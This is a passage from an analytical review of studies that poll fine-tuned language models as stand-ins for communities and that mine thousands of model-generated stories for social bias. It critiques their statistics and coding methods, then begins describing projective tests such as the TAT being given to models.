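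The researchers generated tweets because real ones with the right wording were scarce. Among the 18.7 million tweets they had collected, "Dr. Fauci is a" appeared 427 times, "The pandemic was caused by" six times and "For the pandemic, we blame" never. The covid model still continued "For the pandemic, we blame" 1,000 times, naming Trump in 35 per cent of cases and China in 13.5 per cent. Those figures are hard to check, and Feldman and colleagues did not compare any of their results with a survey. They could at least have coded the 427 real tweets about Fauci in the same way, to see whether the model's tweets matched them.

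It is also unclear whom the models represent. The tweets were selected by keyword, so the chinavirus data would include tweets from people who used "chinavirus" to object to the word. The researchers acknowledged that completions of the prompt "During the pandemic, Asians have been feeling" show how Twitter users in general describe Asians, rather than how Asians describe themselves.

### Restaurant reviews with star ratings

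Yelp reviews come with star ratings, so researchers can check whether a model's output matches the texts it learned from. In *Polling Latent Opinions*, Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same small GPT-2 on reviews of American restaurants. They put every review into a fixed format, with its star rating at the end, so the model would learn to rate its own reviews.

After training on 50,000 reviews, the model generated 10,000 new ones, of which 9,228 had a usable rating. The researchers counted the reviews at each star rating and compared the five counts with those for real reviews. The correlation was 99.6 per cent. Before fine-tuning it was 47.86 per cent, because GPT-2 gave too many four-star ratings and too few five-star ones. Part of the improvement may come from the format, since the original GPT-2 needed a different prompt and sometimes gave marks out of ten, which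 the researchers had to convert.

A correlation over five numbers can also hide a sizeable error. The sentiment classifier labelled 75 per cent of the generated reviews positive, but only 66 per cent of a sample of 10,000 real ones. With samples this large, chance explains less than a percentage point of the difference. The researchers discarded 772 generated reviews that ran on too long to reach a rating, but even if all of those had been negative, the positive share would have been 69 per cent, so the fine-tuned model still produced somewhat too many positive reviews.

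That tendency was much more obvious with the prompt "No vegetarian options". In the real data, 45 of the 75 reviews with this phrase gave one or two stars, and only 13 gave four or five. The model's reviews were mostly positive, and their star distribution had a −63 per cent correlation with the real one. Training on equal numbers of reviews for each rating did not fix this. To get mostly one-star reviews, the researchers had to use a prompt that began "Everything about this place is terrible" and went on to insult the food and the staff.

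Feldman and colleagues suggested that the model has fewer ways to arrive at a negative review, and that it may have kept a positive bias from its original training. GPT-2 may also have given little weight to "no", since the researchers note that language models of the time often ignored "not". When real reviewers mentioned "some", "several" or "many" vegetarian options, 77 per cent of their reviews were positive.

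The researchers then trained five models, one for each star rating. The balance of positive and negative reviews these models generated now had a correlation of 99.97 per cent with the real balance at each rating. But the rating almost determines the sentiment. Among real reviews containing one of the four vegetarian phrases, only one of the 86 with one or two stars was positive, compared with 318 of the 336 with four or five. Models that had learned nothing about vegetarian food could score almost as well, as long as their one-star reviews were negative and their five-star reviews were positive.

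Five separate models also can't show on their own how reviewers as a whole feel about restaurants with no vegetarian options. That depends on how many reviewers give each rating, which the researcher has to get from real reviews.

### Comparing the model with a small sample

The Yelp study claims that a fine-tuned model can be more accurate than a small sample of real data. The test used three-star reviews, where sentiment is mixed. The researchers took 97 real three-star reviews that mentioned no, some, several or many vegetarian options, and treated these as the truth, with 40.25 per cent positive. They then drew small samples from the 97 reviews and compared their errors with those of samples of 1,000 generated reviews. One model had learned from ordinary three-star reviews, and another from a set that left out every review containing the phrase "vegetarian options".

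The last column of this table is our own calculation, not the paper's. It shows the average error that would result from chance alone.

| Source of the reviews | Sample size | Reported error | Error expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 8 | 20.01% | 19.5% |
| Real | 18 | 11.78% | 13.0% |
| Real | 26 | 9.16% | 10.8% |
| Model | 1,000 | 1.89% | 1.7% |
| Model, phrase removed | 1,000 | 3.88% | 1.7% |

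When a share p comes from n randomly chosen reviews, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p near 0.4, this is about √(0.24/n), or 17 percentage points for 8 reviews and 1.5 points for 1,000. The paper's error measure combines the positive and negative shares. If the positive share is too high by d, the negative share is too low by d, so the combined error is √(d² + d²), or about 1.41d. The average size of a random error is about 0.8 standard errors, which gives

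expected error ≈ 1.41 × 0.8 × √(0.24/n) ≈ 1.13 × √(0.24/n)

Chance therefore explains nearly all the gap between eight real reviews and the first model. The larger real samples did slightly better than the formula predicts, probably because a sample of 26 includes more than a quarter of the 97 reviews used as the ground truth.

Eight was also an odd sample size, because it is the average number of negative reviews alone per phrase and star rating in the paper's tables. A search for a phrase finds both positive and negative reviews, which together averaged 26, so 9.16 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with the models' errors.

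The model's larger sample is a real advantage if its output is centred on the right value. Its average squared error is

(bias)² + 0.24/n

where bias is the difference between the share the model would produce in the long run and the true share. Generating more text reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With the phrase removed, the model's average was 37.58 per cent positive, about 2.7 points too low. Even with unlimited generated text, it would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 340 real reviews, because √(0.24/340) is also about 2.7 points.

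That would still be much better than 26 reviews. But the 97 real reviews are also a small sample of what three-star reviewers might write about vegetarian options, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the true bias could be close to zero or several times larger than it appears.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a general method for dealing with this problem. In one of its examples, 40 per cent of real people would give a certain answer, but the model gives it 60 per cent of the time. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and so narrow with 18 or more that it excludes the true 40 per cent. The method uses similar questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated answers for which the interval still usually contains the human result. For yes-or-no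 questions, that number is also a rough estimate of how many real respondents the model is worth.

### Whether the model knew anything about vegetarian options

Feldman and colleagues argued that the model trained without the phrase had extrapolated from other reviews to a topic it had never seen. A simpler possibility is that it produced typical three-star reviews. If about 40 per cent of all three-star reviews are positive, the model would get nearly the right answer even if the prompt had no effect. The researchers could have calculated that percentage with the reviews and classifier they had, but they did not report it. They could also have given the same model the neutral prompt "review:" to check whether the vegetarian prompts made any difference.

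The test also combined results for the four phrases. Among the real three-star reviews, 4 of the 17 with "no vegetarian options" were positive, compared with 8 of the 14 with "some vegetarian options". A useful poll would capture such differences, but a single combined percentage cannot show whether the model captured them.

The researchers removed only the training reviews that contained the exact phrase "vegetarian options", so a complaint about "nothing for vegetarians" or praise for a vegan menu could remain. One generated review they quote praises a restaurant's veggie burger without using the phrase. A stricter test would remove every review that mentions vegetarian or vegan food and compare the result with the figure for three-star reviews in general.

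Fine-tuned models do extrapolate to other topics, though not necessarily accurately. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on left-coded material about either the economy or music also shifted their answers to Pew survey questions on gun policy, family and sexual harassment. This extrapolation may give the right answer for a community whose members hold the usual package of left-wing views, but it could produce a stereotype of a community that combines left-wing economics with opposition to gun control.

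### Checks against real surveys

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared polls of fine-tuned models with a survey of people. They trained one GPT-2 model on 4.76 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans, identifying users' parties from the politicians they followed. Each model wrote 1,000 continuations of each prompt about 30 public figures and social groups, and a classifier scored their sentiment. The researchers used these scores to predict whether Democrats or Republicans had rated each person or group higher on average in a survey by the American National Election Studies.

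With the best of four prompts, "X is the" (or "X are the"), the models were right 97.33 per cent of the time over five runs. The other three prompts scored between 85 and 96 per cent, and always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70 per cent. Searching the real tweets for surnames and other keywords, then scoring the sentiment of the results, gave 93.33 per cent, which is about one item out of 30 below the best prompt. About two-thirds of the tweets generated with the best prompt also appeared in the training data, so the models were often repeating real tweets.

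Jiang and colleagues also trained a single model on both parties' tweets and asked it to answer "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". It scored 38 to 55 per cent, worse than always choosing the Democrats. As with the Yelp ratings, the method worked only when the researchers separated the groups before training.

Predicting which party likes someone more is much easier than predicting how much each party likes them. Both models rated the Democratic politician Andrew Yang highly, but Republicans in the survey gave him only 29 out of 100. A search of the real tweets also ranked him near the top for both parties, so in this case the model matched the tweets even though they did not reflect Republican opinion.

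Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues tested the two links separately in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024). To test whether a model's output matches its training texts, they mixed tweets that people had labelled happy or sad in different proportions, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a base model, on each mixture, and asked each resulting model a survey question about mood. The probability of the answer "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets.

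To test the method against people, they fine-tuned the model separately on each of 35 weeks of tweets by a panel of 21,576 British users, from November 2019 to June 2020, and compared its answers with weekly surveys by the polling company YouGov. The model's estimates of several emotions, including fear, sadness and frustration, rose and fell with the survey results, but its estimates of optimism moved in the opposite direction. A conventional classifier applied directly to the tweets made the same mistake about optimism and did slightly better overall on the four emotions it could measure. Unlike the classifier, the fine-tuned model could answer questions for which nobody had built a classifier, such as whether people approved of the government. Its estimates of disapproval of the government followed the survey closely.

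The method could track only changes over time. Ahnert and colleagues explain that whether the model rates "happy" or "scared" as more probable in a given week depends on its original training. A pollster could therefore use the method to show that fear had risen since last week, but not that 30 per cent of people were afraid.

More recent studies often train models on survey answers instead of a community's own writing. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues used 3,362 questions and 70,000 pairs of groups and responses from opinion surveys. Training on this data reduced the gap between the model's predictions and people's answers by up to 46 per cent, including on surveys and groups that were not in the training data. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model trained on published statistics predicted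 the direction of differences between groups about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, though the author founded the company that sells a product based on it. These models can fill gaps between surveys but need surveys to train on, whereas polling a model trained on a community's writing was meant to work without them.

Some groups may also be harder to represent than others. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), the model took the liberal group's position on 82 per cent of the political test questions before any fine-tuning. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained a separate model on the survey answers of each party, candidate or respondent, and every training method did worse on centrist and right-leaning groups. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the original model or the difficulty of learning those groups' views from survey answers.

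Researchers still fine-tune models on communities' own writing. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026) used comments from 112 Reddit forums and grouped users in five different ways. The more recognisable a model's community was, the less its text resembled real text overall. This is a concern for polling because a model could make a community recognisable by exaggerating its distinctive traits. The study did not compare the text with a survey. *Handle with CARE* (2026) instead gave existing models a description of each community and compared their output with real reactions in 207 Reddit forums. The descriptions helped considerably, particularly for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so fine-tuning may no longer be necessary for some of these tasks.

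### Drawing conclusions about a population

A survey can correct a model's bias if it asks some of the same questions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, describe a method that starts with the average prediction for a large population and adds the average error among people who answered a real survey:

estimate = average prediction + average of (real answer − predicted answer)

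Suppose a model predicts 60 per cent approval in the whole population. It predicts 62 per cent among the survey respondents, but 52 per cent of them actually approve. The correction is −10 points, so the estimate is 50 per cent. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a survey of n people with this correction is as precise as an uncorrected survey of n/(1 − R²) people. An R² of 0.10 improves precision as much as interviewing 11 per cent more people.

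Wei and Zhu tested this on 83 questions about opinions and health. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data gave gains of about 7 to 12 per cent when estimating averages, and language models gave smaller gains.

With this formula, polling a single community's model can improve the estimate only if the model predicts different answers for different members. If it predicts the same value c for everyone, the estimate is c plus the average real answer minus c, which is just the survey result. Separate models for Democrats and Republicans could still help estimate the average across both parties, because the two models' predictions differ.

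No such correction is available for people who lived before opinion surveys, whom some researchers hope to study with models trained on historical texts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood and colleagues (2025) found that a modern model fine-tuned on period prose produced text that fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell it from authentic text. They tentatively concluded that a model may have to be trained on period prose from the start. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that even a good model of historical texts may not be a good model of the minds that wrote them. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that surviving texts over-represent people who could write and had connections to institutions. A model trained on those texts therefore contains much less information about what everyone else thought, and generating more text from it does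 not add any.

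## Extracting associations from thousands of generated stories

A large enough collection of stories lets researchers look for associations without deciding in advance which ones to expect. Most tests of social bias start with a known stereotype, such as the forgetful old man, and check whether a model repeats it. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) instead generated tens of thousands of very short stories, used a second model to list each character's traits, and searched the lists for traits that appear more often with some groups than with others.

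### From a story to a list of traits

The stories came from three small models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, released in 2024, and Qwen3-8B, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in 2025. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for a story of at most ten sentences, for example "featuring John at the location of school in a real-world situation". They varied the character and the place, using 87 places in ten categories, from hospitals and prisons to yoga studios and Apple's headquarters. They indicated gender through first names such as Emily and John, and stated race and religion outright, as in "Lamar, black race" or "Henry, a Muslim".

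In the main version, each story has two characters from different groups. This version produced 8,700 stories for gender and 10,440 each for race and religion. Pan and colleagues also tried transplanting hidden states from one prompt to another, but most of their results come from ordinary generated text.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acts as the coder, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Extraction.** The coder lists each character's defining traits, roles and habits, using only what the story states. It then compares its list with the story and removes or rewrites anything unsupported.
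2. **Splitting.** The coder breaks up compound phrases, so "confident public speaker" becomes "confident" and "public speaker". Another pass removes details, so "plays with John after class" becomes "plays with a friend after class".
3. **Merging.** A program combines phrases that mean nearly the same thing, such as "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter".
4. **Selection.** Within each category of places, the program keeps a concept for a group if it has a distinctiveness score above zero and passes a chi-squared test.
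5. **Removing definitions.** The coder discards concepts that could only ever apply to one group, such as "female" for women.

Each surviving combination of group, concept and category of places counts as one "bias association". For example, the smaller Llama model associated women with "nervous" in legal and political settings when given the basic two-character prompt.

The merging step relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase. The program measures how similar two embeddings a and b are by the cosine of the angle between them:

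cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Pan and colleagues merged phrases with a similarity of about 0.63 or higher. A lower threshold would have combined more phrases with different meanings, and a higher one would have left more synonyms separate. Some synonyms still stayed separate. For example, the framework counted "nervous" and "experienced anxiety" as two of the top ten associations for women, both in healthcare settings.

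After merging phrases into groups, the program labels each group with one of its original phrases, chosen at random. This random choice may explain why "collaborates with a Buddhist" is one of the top associations for Buddhists. The prompts never put two Buddhists in the same story, so either the random label replaced a more sensible phrase or the coder gave the trait to the wrong character.

The last step removes very little, because it keeps any concept that could apply to even one other group. "Meditates" therefore counts as a bias association for Buddhists. But a prompt that introduces William as "a Buddhist" strongly suggests that his religion should matter in the story, and a statistical test can't show whether his meditation reflects a stereotype or a sensible response to the prompt.

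### A flaw in the distinctiveness score

To calculate the score for a concept Y and a group A, the program counts how many of A's characters in a category of places have Y on their lists. It then subtracts the smallest count for any other group and divides by the number of lists for A:

S(Y, A) = (n_A(Y) − min n_B(Y)) / N_A

The formula takes the minimum over all the other groups B and sets negative results to zero. Pan and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the concept is much more frequent with A than with any other group. This is correct for two groups. With three or more, the formula compares A with the other group where the concept is least frequent, so A can score high even if the concept is far more frequent with a third group.

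Suppose three groups have 200 stories each, and the coder finds "anxious" in 30, 80 and 10 of them:

| Group | Stories with "anxious" | Score | Score if the largest other count is subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 80 | (80 − 10)/200 = 0.35 | (80 − 30)/200 = 0.25 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first group gets a score of 0.10 although "anxious" is well over twice as common in the second.

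The chi-squared test does not correct this. It compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the concept were equally common in every group. Here that would be 40 stories with "anxious" and 160 without it in each group. The test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = (10² + 40² + 30²)/40 + (10² + 40² + 30²)/160 = 81.25

With three groups, any value above 5.99 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the test shows very clearly that the groups differ. As Pan and colleagues note, it does not show which group stands out, so they rely on the score for that. The framework would therefore record "anxious" as an association for both the first and second groups.

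The published results contain several such pairs. In legal and political settings, "anxious" is a top association for both white and Asian characters, as "entrepreneur" is for both Black and Middle Eastern characters in economic settings. With four racial groups, one concept can count up to three times, once for every group except the lowest. This probably helps explain why the framework found between 590 and 684 associations for each racial group under the basic two-character prompt, but only 277 for women and 167 for men. The higher totals for race do not show that the model is more biased about race than about gender.

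### Testing thousands of concepts

A concept passes the chi-squared test if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of finding differences at least as large as those observed if the concept were really equally common in every group. A threshold of 0.05 is reasonable for a single test, but if a researcher tests 2,000 concepts that are really equally common across groups, about 100 will pass by chance. The distinctiveness score will not filter them out, since a concept can also appear more often in one group than another by chance.

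Pan and colleagues don't describe a correction for multiple tests or report how many concepts they tested, in either the paper or its appendix, so the number of false associations can't be calculated directly. It can be roughly estimated from the average p-values in the appendix. When associations are due only to chance, p-values below 0.05 are spread fairly evenly and average about 0.025. For men in stories with one character, the 113 associations had an average p-value of 0.024, so nearly all of them could be due to chance. For women in the basic two-character stories, the average was 0.013, so up to about half could be due to chance. The averages for religious groups in one-character stories were lower, at about 0.010, and many of those associations, such as meditating Buddhists, are obviously real features of the stories.

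Real differences can also be tiny. The average score for women in the basic two-character stories was 0.0045, which according to the formula is a gap of less than half a percentage point. It is unclear how many stories that represents, because some of the averages do not fit the formula. For men in one-character stories, the average score was 0.0018, but the formula should give at least 0.0033. No category of places had more than 1,200 such stories about men, and a concept had to appear with at least four men and no women to pass the test. The researchers seem to have divided by a larger number than the formula specifies.

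Holm's method is a standard way to correct for multiple tests. It sorts the p-values from m tests and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Four tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 would all pass without a correction. With Holm's method, only the first passes, because 0.01 is below 0.05/4 but 0.02 is above 0.05/3. For a framework meant to discover new associations, it would be even better to find candidate associations in half of the stories and test only those candidates on the other half.

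### How the prompt changes the count

The basic two-character stories were overwhelmingly cheerful, with characters who cooperate and support each other. Pan and colleagues therefore wrote a "balanced" prompt that asked for both good and bad experiences, and a "negative" one that asked for bad experiences and told the model not to force a happy ending. These are some of the totals for the smaller Llama model:

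| Prompt | Women | Men | Asian | Black | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 169 | 113 | 335 | 435 | 968 |
| Two characters, basic | 277 | 167 | 684 | 590 | 832 |
| Two characters, balanced | 423 | 251 | 651 | 591 | 856 |
| Two characters, negative | 524 | 329 | 674 | 632 | 856 |

With the same model, the negative prompt produced nearly twice as many associations for women as the basic prompt. But in Pan and colleagues' totals, the basic prompt produced more than the negative one for Asian, Middle Eastern and Buddhist characters, although they write that the negative prompt consistently produced the most.

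The negative prompt also changed the associations. Women were already associated with "nervous" in the basic stories, and the negative prompt added "easily frustrated". Men's top associations were mostly about being supportive under the basic prompt, but included "apologetic" and "incarcerated" under the negative one.

A higher total does not necessarily mean more bias. If a prompt leads to more varied stories, the coder will extract more concepts, and more of them will pass the test by chance. Generating more stories from the same prompt would also raise the total, because smaller differences would become significant. A better way to compare prompts is to take a fixed list of concepts and compare how large the gaps between groups are.

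### How accurate is the coder?

Pan and colleagues checked their coder more thoroughly than many researchers do. They labelled a sample of 50 stories and 100 concepts themselves, and found the following:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extraction | found 98.6% of the relevant traits, and 93.3% of the traits it listed were correct |
| Splitting | 97.1% correct |
| Merging | no merged group mixed different meanings (homogeneity of 1), but some synonyms stayed apart (completeness of 0.89) |
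| Removing definitions | 98% correct |

These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers marked the coder's lists as right or wrong, which tends to produce more agreement than writing their own lists first and comparing the two. They also chose the merging threshold because it gave good scores, and they do not mention using a separate sample to choose it. Merging phrases from 50 stories is also easier than merging phrases from thousands, because a larger collection contains more pairs of unrelated phrases with similar embeddings.

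A more serious problem is that high overall accuracy can hide errors that affect one group more than another. The gender stories set in healthcare include 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Suppose the coder wrongly adds "anxious" to the lists of ten women and no men, perhaps because it labels hesitation as anxiety in Emily but as caution in John. If nobody in these stories is really anxious, the coder's errors alone would produce counts of 10 and 0, a p-value of about 0.0015, and a score of 0.01, which is more than twice the average for women. A random sample of 50 of these women would have a 60 per cent chance of including none of the errors.

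A simple way to test whether the coder contributes to an association is to swap the names and pronouns in each story and code it again. If the coder labels John "anxious" only after he is renamed Emily, it is producing part of the association. Pan and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Virtue maps

Coding errors are easier to see in a much smaller project, *The Moral Pulse of the Machine*, which von Csefalvay (2023) published on his blog together with the code. He wanted to find out which virtues a model ranks above others. He asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for stories in which three animals, each with a virtue, pursue an object. He then sent each story back to GPT-3.5 and asked it to name the animals' virtues and identify the winner, meaning the animal whose virtue mattered most. A program recorded the winner's virtue as having beaten the other two, and the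 results from many stories form a map of which virtues tend to beat which.

In the example he prints, Oliver the wise owl, Jasper the brave snake and Felix the loyal turtle go in search of an enchanted gem. GPT-3.5 named Felix as the winner. The coder received the whole story, but the blog post prints only the first three paragraphs, which end before the animals set off, so readers can't check whether Felix deserved to win. The coder's choice of "kindness" as Oliver's virtue is doubtful, because the story introduces him as wise and mentions his vast knowledge before his kind heart. The map would therefore show loyalty beating kindness, when the story may have been about loyalty beating wisdom.

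To simplify the map, von Csefalvay asked GPT-3.5 to sort the virtues into the six Dungeons & Dragons abilities: strength, dexterity, constitution, intelligence, wisdom and charisma. GPT-3.5 put "strength" under constitution and "wisdom" under intelligence, although both have their own categories. It put "courage" under charisma because the prompt gave that as an example. None of the 15 virtues ended up under strength. A category with no virtues can't prevail over another, so the sorting may fully explain von Csefalvay's conclusion that strength "rarely prevails over anything".

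His other conclusions contradict each other. He writes that charisma is more powerful than wisdom and that character beats everything else, including "smarts", but later writes that the model really thinks intelligence is more important than charisma. The maps he shows are based on ten stories. Each story compares the winner with two other virtues, so together they cover at most 20 of the 105 possible pairs.

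The post makes an interesting argument for narrative prompting. When von Csefalvay asked directly whether intelligence or charisma matters more for achieving great goals, the model answered that it depends. He argues that a story does not allow this hedging, because one of the virtues has to prevail. However, his story prompt told the model to determine which virtue would be most crucial, and his direct question did not. A fair comparison would have told the model to choose one in both cases. A story can also end without one virtue prevailing, for instance if all three animals succeed together, but the coder's form required a single winner.

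Von Csefalvay goes further and claims that people who want the truth from a language model should ask it for a story instead of an opinion. If that were right, a model's stories should reveal its beliefs at least as reliably as its direct answers do.

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues found evidence against this in *TALES* (2026), a study of generated stories about life in India. They recruited 108 people from 71 regions to read 540 stories by six models, in English and Indian languages, and mark anything that misrepresented their culture. The readers found at least one problem in 88 per cent of the stories, counting spelling mistakes and lapses of logic as well as clichés and false details about rituals or clothing. In an earlier round with GPT-4, one reader objected to a story that served khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast.

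The researchers then turned the errors into questions and asked the models directly. On average, the models answered 76.9 per cent correctly in English and 59.8 per cent in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that lack of knowledge can't explain most of the errors, and that the models fail to apply what they know when they generate a story. The percentages are averages over all models and questions, so they don't show that each model knew the facts it got wrong in its own stories. Even so, a false detail in a story is weak evidence that a model would treat it as true elsewhere.

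### Plots that every group shares

The methods described so far compare groups, so they can miss a pattern that appears in every group. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found such a pattern by reading generated stories. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using prompts that asked for, for example, "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The 11,800 stories are full of national symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine.

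Apart from local details, the plots are nearly identical. In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, learns that the community is losing touch with its past, organises an event that revives it, and decides to stay. The heroine of a Norwegian story may hear about the problem from forest spirits, and in a Ghanaian story the young people have forgotten their traditions because of smartphones. Some Indian stories are about leaving the village to get an education, but in many of these the protagonist comes back.

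If the framework of Pan and colleagues were applied to these stories, it would detect details that vary by country, such as fjords, but would probably miss the plot the stories share. If "revives a community tradition" appeared in 45 of the 50 stories for every country, subtracting the smallest count from any of the others would leave zero, and the chi-squared test would find no difference. To show that the plot is unusually common, researchers need to compare these stories with stories from outside the collection, such as those by people or other models. Rettberg and Wigers describe stories by people as far more diverse, but note that Hallmark films were formulaic long before language models.

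The article was awaiting peer review when it appeared, and its account of the plot relies partly on close reading of stories from selected countries. It covers only one model and essentially one prompt. Asking for a "Norwegian story" also encourages the model to write about Norwegian heritage, so asking for a story set in Oslo might produce fewer village festivals. The title describes the stories as favouring stability over change, which could easily sound like a conservative opinion. As with the dangerous wolves, that interpretation would need evidence from outside fiction.

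### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Researchers have focused particularly on gender in children's stories. Lucy and Bamman (2021) found that GPT-3's stories associated female characters more often with domestic settings and passive roles. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extends this early work to eight languages.

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found 55.26 per cent more attributes to do with appearance in generated bedtime stories when the child in the story was a girl than when it was a boy, a figure that is widely quoted. They collected 5,531 stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model, with prompts such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Other prompts also gave the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did so in the rest. The researchers sorted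 the resulting 2,536 attributes into physical, emotional, mental, moral and other.

The increase is relative, so if 100 stories about boys mentioned 40 physical attributes, 100 stories about girls would mention about 62. The physical category also covers more than looks, since the researchers' examples include a "soft and gentle voice" as well as curly blond hair.

GPT-4o coded more than four-fifths of the stories, some of which it had also generated. To check its coding, Rooein and colleagues again used embeddings, this time to measure how similar the lists of attributes were. The average similarity was 84.5 between the two people's lists and 75.5 between people's lists and GPT-4o's. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. The heroes of bedtime stories tend to be kind, brave and curious, so even lists from two unrelated stories might look quite similar. The check also does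 not show whether GPT-4o is more likely to list a girl's hair than a boy's. Calculating the increase from only the 1,000 stories that people coded would settle that.

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, studied a much larger collection of 62,873 stories by 16 models. Their prompts specified who was telling the story, the country the family came from and whether the child was a daughter or a son. The researchers compared stories that differed only in the child's gender. They counted words from published lists, such as those for agency (acting and achieving) and communion (caring and belonging), instead of having a model code the stories. They corrected for multiple tests using Holm's method.

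For 50 matched pairs of stories, three people also judged which story placed more emphasis on each theme. The last column of the table shows how well the difference in word counts correlated with their judgements:

| Theme | Words per 1,000, daughters | Words per 1,000, sons | Adjusted difference for sons | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% | 0.25 |
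| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% | 0.67 |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% | 0.04 |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% | 0.12 |

The differences in vocabulary are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they persist in recent models. All 15 models with enough data used more agency words relative to communion words in stories for sons, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. The difference was largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ratio of agency to communion words was about 49 per cent higher for sons.

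The meaning of these differences is less certain. The communion count is a fairly good guide to what people notice in a story. For the other three themes, the confidence intervals for the correlations include zero, so a story with more agency words may not seem to readers to be more about agency. A hero who "decides" and "achieves" throughout a story may still be less active than one who digs her way out of a dungeon. The counts also include every character, and a story for a daughter does not necessarily have a girl as its hero. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their main results as differences in language rather than in what the characters do.

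They also had a model judge the same 50 pairs, which they call "GPT Astra-6" (presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Its agreement with the people was between 0.18 and 0.36 for the four themes in the table, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three people agreed with each other much more, at 0.76 to 0.80 on a similar scale. Researchers therefore can't assume that a newer and more capable model will code stories the way people do. The result doesn't show that Pan and colleagues' coder was equally unreliable, because judging which of two stories emphasises agency more is harder than listing traits that a story states outright.

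### Harm without a claim about beliefs

Many researchers in this area would reply that they don't need to know what a model believes. If a model gives girls stories about looking pretty and boys stories about slaying dragons, children hear those stories whatever goes on inside the model. Muthukumarana and colleagues state the underlying principle that changing a child's gender should not systematically restrict the roles and abilities in the stories when a parent has not mentioned the child's interests. Whether a model violates this principle depends only on its output, so researchers should look for violations in the text.

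This is a good reply, and it changes which checks matter most. A researcher interested in harm needs prompts that resemble parents' real requests and coding that matches what listeners take from a story. Studying the model's internal representations might help explain or fix the problem, but it isn't necessary to establish that the problem exists.

The difference is also small. By the averages above, a 200-word story contains about 7.0 agency words if it is for a son and 6.4 if it is for a daughter. No child would notice that in a single story, but hundreds of stories could have a larger effect. Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the stories harm children psychologically, or that the models' stories are more stereotyped than people's.

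The reply holds only for claims about the output. Pan and colleagues also write that their framework offers insight into how models "encode" associations between groups and descriptions, which is a claim about the models' internals.

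## Projective tests given to language models

For about a century, psychologists have used stories and other free responses to study things that people cannot or will not report about themselves. In a *projective test*, a person responds to something ambiguous, such as an inkblot, a vague picture or an unfinished sentence, and a psychologist interprets the response for signs of the person's character and concerns. Researchers now give these tests to language models, partly because models may have memorised the standard questionnaires or may describe themselves flatteringly when answering them.

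### How the tests work with people

The *projective hypothesis* is that people reveal something of their personality when they make sense of ambiguous material. It grew out of Freud's idea that people protect themselves by unconsciously attributing their own unwanted traits and impulses to others. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb explain in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (2000) that laboratory studies offer little evidence that people do this. But most projective tests need only a weaker claim, called *assimilative projection*, which few psychologists dispute. It holds that people's personalities, needs and experiences influence how they interpret ambiguous things.

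Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray developed the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) at Harvard in the 1930s. The psychologist shows a person cards with ambiguous social scenes and asks for a story about each one, including what is happening, what led up to it, what the characters are thinking and feeling, and how it ends. Sentence completion tests give the person an opening to finish, such as "If my mother ..."

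The TAT originally had no standard scoring system. Many psychologists now use SCORS-G, the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale – Global Rating Method. "Object relations" is a psychoanalytic term for how a person mentally represents other people and relationships. The coder rates each story from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, where higher scores indicate healthier or more mature functioning:

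| Dimension | What the coder rates |
|---|---|
| Complexity of representations | how rich and distinct the characters' inner lives are |
| Affective quality | how kind or malevolent relationships are |
| Investment in relationships | how deeply characters care about each other |
| Investment in moral standards | how seriously characters take right and wrong |
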